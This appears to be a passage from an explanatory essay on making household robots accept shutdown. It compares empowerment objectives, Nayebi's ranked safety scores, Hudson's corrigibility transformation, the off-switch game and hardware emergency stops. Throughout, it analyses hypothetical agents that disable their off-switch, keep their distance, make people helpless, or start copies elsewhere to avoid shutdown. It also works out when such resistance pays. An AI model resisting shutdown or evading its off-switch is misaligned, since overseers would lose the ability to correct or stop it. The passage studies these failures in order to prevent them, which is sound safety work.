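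Turning the idea into a formula has proved hard. Harms first defined a person's power as how well things turn out, judged by the person's values, when they act on those values, minus how well things turn out when they act on other values drawn at random. Harms later withdrew the formula because of a serious flaw. An agent can widen the difference by making the second outcome worse, and in some cases this would reward it for ruining the world that people actually live in.

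A household robot would have a similar incentive if designers rewarded it for its contribution, *d* = *y* − *x*, instead of for people's empowerment. Making a person helpless lowers *x*, what they could do alone, and so raises *d*. Heitzig and Potham's objective avoids this particular problem because it never subtracts *x*.

### Ranking access to the switch above the task

Ranking the objectives can also stop larger gains from outweighing the switch, but the result depends on which comes first. Heitzig and Potham suggest in passing that a robot could follow one person's wishes as long as people's long-term power doesn't fall. In the house, the penalty would rise from 12.5 to 50 if the robot were gone for good, so this rule would require it to refuse every order to scrap itself.

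Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, puts people's control first. The agent has five scores, which it adds up with decreasing weights:

1. deference, which rewards it for waiting for a person's approval before it acts
2. access to the switch, which penalizes any change in the chance that the off-switch works
3. truthfulness
4. low impact, which penalizes actions that close off or open up other possibilities
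5. the ordinary task

The gaps between the weights have to be large enough that gains on lower-weighted scores can't make up for a loss on a higher-weighted one. If the task is worth between −1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. Acting without approval loses 14 points, because the deference score, which has a weight of 7, drops from +1 to −1. Lying, high impact and the task together can change the total by at most 13. Nayebi proves that in a game with a single decision, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth.

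The robot's upkeep then depends on approval and on the fifth score. The agent waits for a person to approve each action, including charging, so designers would have to give standing approval for charging and routine repairs when nobody is home. Nayebi mentions preserving the power supply as something the fourth score could track. That score penalizes changes in either direction, so it would encourage a robot to keep its battery charged but penalize recharging an empty one.

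A harder problem appears when the agent plans over many steps. With the weights above, it earns 11 points per step for deferring and telling the truth, and nothing once it is off. Suppose it expects the person to switch it off after the present step. Disabling the switch without approval would lose it at most 22 points, once, but would let it earn 11 points at every later step. If the discount factor γ is above two thirds, the agent earns more in total by disabling the switch and deferring in later steps than by allowing the shutdown.

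Nayebi's multi-step guarantee excludes this case by requiring that the gaps between the weights exceed everything at stake in later steps. But raising the weights also raises what is at stake, so the condition can hold only if γ is below about 0.1. The robot needs a γ of about 0.8 to make even a one-step repair of a badly worn part. A robot with a longer horizon might still behave well, but the proof doesn't cover it. Designers could try to fix this by also awarding the full points for deference and truthfulness after a shutdown.

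### Planning as if people will not intervene

Hudson's method keeps the long horizon but removes the advantage of resisting, turning almost any goal into one that accepts shutdown. It first lets the agent reject a shutdown or a change of goal without penalty, through a yes-or-no choice that comes with each action. The agent then has no reason to put effort into unplugging the switch.

The designers score each action by what it would have achieved under the original goal if the agent had refused shutdown, whether or not it does refuse. Refusing therefore gains nothing, and a small bonus for accepting makes accepting score higher. The agent maximizes only the score of its present action, but that score includes the action's predicted long-term consequences.

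Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, unplugging the switch carries a penalty of 1, and the bonus is 0.1. A person is about to tell the agent to stop.

| Agent's choice | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Unplug the switch, then work | 9 | 9.1 |
| Work and stop when told | 0 | 10.1 |

Under Hudson's method, stopping when told goes from the robot's worst choice to its best. The ranking of the actions themselves doesn't change, so a robot whose original goal calls for charging and repair still does both. In theory, the method therefore makes the robot accept shutdown without ending its self-maintenance. Hudson also distinguishes proper shutdown channels from improper ones, so a robot could accept its owner's order and still protect itself from a vandal.

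Hudson tested this in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to cross tiles that could shut it down, some authorized to do so and some unauthorized. It could press buttons to disable either kind. Agents with the transformed goal usually disabled only the unauthorized kind. Ordinary agents, agents with an extra reward for accepting shutdown, and agents that always had to accept authorized shutdowns almost never followed this pattern.

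In the second, the agent picked ripe and unripe fruit, and if it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it was given a new goal of picking only ripe fruit. The transformed agent came closest to the intended behaviour. An agent with a large reward for accepting corrections did nearly as well overall, but it often passed up ripe fruit next to it to go and get corrected. A later version of *Corrigibility Transformation*, from 2026, extends the theory to interruptions in the middle of an action. It also reports corrigible behaviour in language models that received the transformed goal as an instruction.

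The method predicts outcomes as if the agent will never give way to people, so it leaves out the steps in which the robot is off. This matters for household robots, because a robot that plans this way has no reason to keep people able to manage without it, or to avoid being halfway down the stairs with someone when they press pause. If the original goal modelled breakdowns, that would restore the first reason and part of the second. Hudson also notes that the agent is indifferent to disrupting the switch if doing so has no disadvantage for it, so designers have to make sure there is one.

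### Doubt about the robot's own usefulness

In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, an agent accepts shutdown because it is uncertain whether its actions help. In the earlier example of the faulty door locks, the robot believes that it adds 2 bits to the person's empowerment, but a fault could mean that it takes away 1. If it puts the chance of a fault at 10% and keeps running regardless of what the person does, it expects to add 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 bits. If it leaves the switch working and the person presses it exactly when there is a fault, it expects to add 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits, which is 0.1 more.

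The advantage is small, and people's mistakes can remove it. If the person is wrong more than about one time in 19, the robot does better by ignoring the switch. That limit would rise to one time in three for a robot that sees an even chance of a fault, and fall to zero for a robot that is certain of its usefulness. As the robot gathers evidence that its locks work, it has less reason not to interfere with the switch.

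A robot's doubt about how much it helps people has little effect on its upkeep, because even a robot that expects to contribute little will make repairs that take only its own time. The doubt mainly reduces how much of people's money the robot will spend on itself.

The agent must also have the right goal, since it can treat a person's decision as evidence only if it is trying to do what people want. Hudson considers this the main obstacle. Partial information is another, which Andrew Garber and colleagues studied in a later version of the game. According to Nayebi's summary, they found that giving the person more information can make the agent less inclined to wait for them, because waiting reveals something about what the agent knows.

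Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise between their approach and this one. The robot would begin without any view of what people want and gradually learn which goals are more likely. The measure of power would then give those goals more weight. An order to shut down could count as evidence about the person's goals, which it can't in their present formula.

### Leaving the robot's existence out of its plans

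Mao proposes designing agents that are indifferent to their own existence, meaning that switching one off changes its score only through the effect on its goal. A robot that maximizes human empowerment without a self-term already meets this condition, but it would still disable its destroy button. Similarly, in Mao's own example, an AI built to preserve human knowledge would support a better successor but "may resist" a shutdown it judges unjustified, because the shutdown would set back its goal.

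Mao forbids the planner to treat its continued existence as something it can change to reach its goal. Mao admits that a capable planner could get round the ban by using another name for the same thing, such as "task continuity". A stricter version would forbid the planner to use any quantity that rises and falls with its own operation, whatever it is called.

For a robot, such quantities include the charge in its battery and the wear in its joints. The stricter ban would stop it from guarding its off-switch, but also from charging in time or stepping back from the stairs. It would also rule out modelling breakdown, since the robot couldn't compare a future in which it works with one in which it doesn't. Separate controllers, such as one that enforces an energy constraint, would have to handle all the upkeep.

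Elliott Thornley's approach has a similar problem. As Hudson describes it, the agent decides as though nothing it does can affect how long it goes on acting. This removes its reason to avoid the off-switch, but it could also remove a robot's reason to charge, since charging extends how long the robot can act. The proposal suits a robot only if designers can apply it to shutdown by people but not to battery failure.

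Mao also suggests rewarding an AI separately for each episode of work, so that it gains nothing from being around for the next one. If a household robot's episodes end each evening, it has no reason to charge overnight.

### Stops outside the robot's planning

Engineers give industrial machines an emergency stop that works regardless of the machine's objective. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the stop to work at all times and to override every other function. Pressing it either cuts power to the motors at once or brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. The robot that followed a co-worker had a similar safeguard.

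A separate emergency-stop circuit doesn't depend on the robot's estimate of its own contribution, and it doesn't interfere with self-maintenance. But the robot's planner can still predict that someone will use it. In Hudson's version of the off-switch game, an agent that can ignore requests to stop does best by ignoring them and leaving the off-switch alone, while an agent that can't ignore them does best by unplugging the switch beforehand. An emergency stop can therefore lead the robot to resist shutdown earlier.

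Protecting the shutdown circuit from the robot's own hands prevents only the most direct form of resistance. The robot could still keep its distance, like the game companion that stayed out of the player's line of fire, or put a locked door between itself and the person. *The shutdown problem* describes a shutdown button as a natural idea, provided it is always operational and within people's control. An independent circuit can keep the button operational, but whether it stays within people's control also depends on where the robot goes and what it tells people.

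The robot could also affect whether people want to press the button. In the earlier example, where the robot couldn't disable the destroy button, it gained by letting the person become helpless, because they then never pressed it. Modelling a 2% breakdown rate reverses this, with a penalty of 38 if the person sometimes presses the button and 68 if they become helpless. A rate of about 0.4% is enough to make helplessness the worse outcome. A fixed switch stops the robot from blocking the button, and modelling breakdown also removes its reason to make people afraid to press it.

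An emergency stop also has to be safe to use, or people will hesitate to press it. A robot that carries people downstairs needs arm brakes that hold without power, or a controlled halt that first sets the person down.

An off switch on one machine does not stop programs running elsewhere, and a robot might hand its work to other agents or start copies of its software on other computers. Hudson's method can extend to the agents that an agent creates, although it is hard to define which agents count as its creations. Nayebi requires every new agent to inherit the same five scores, but someone could tamper with an agent afterwards. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the rules, although it is feasible to check that an agent behaves for a fixed number of steps.
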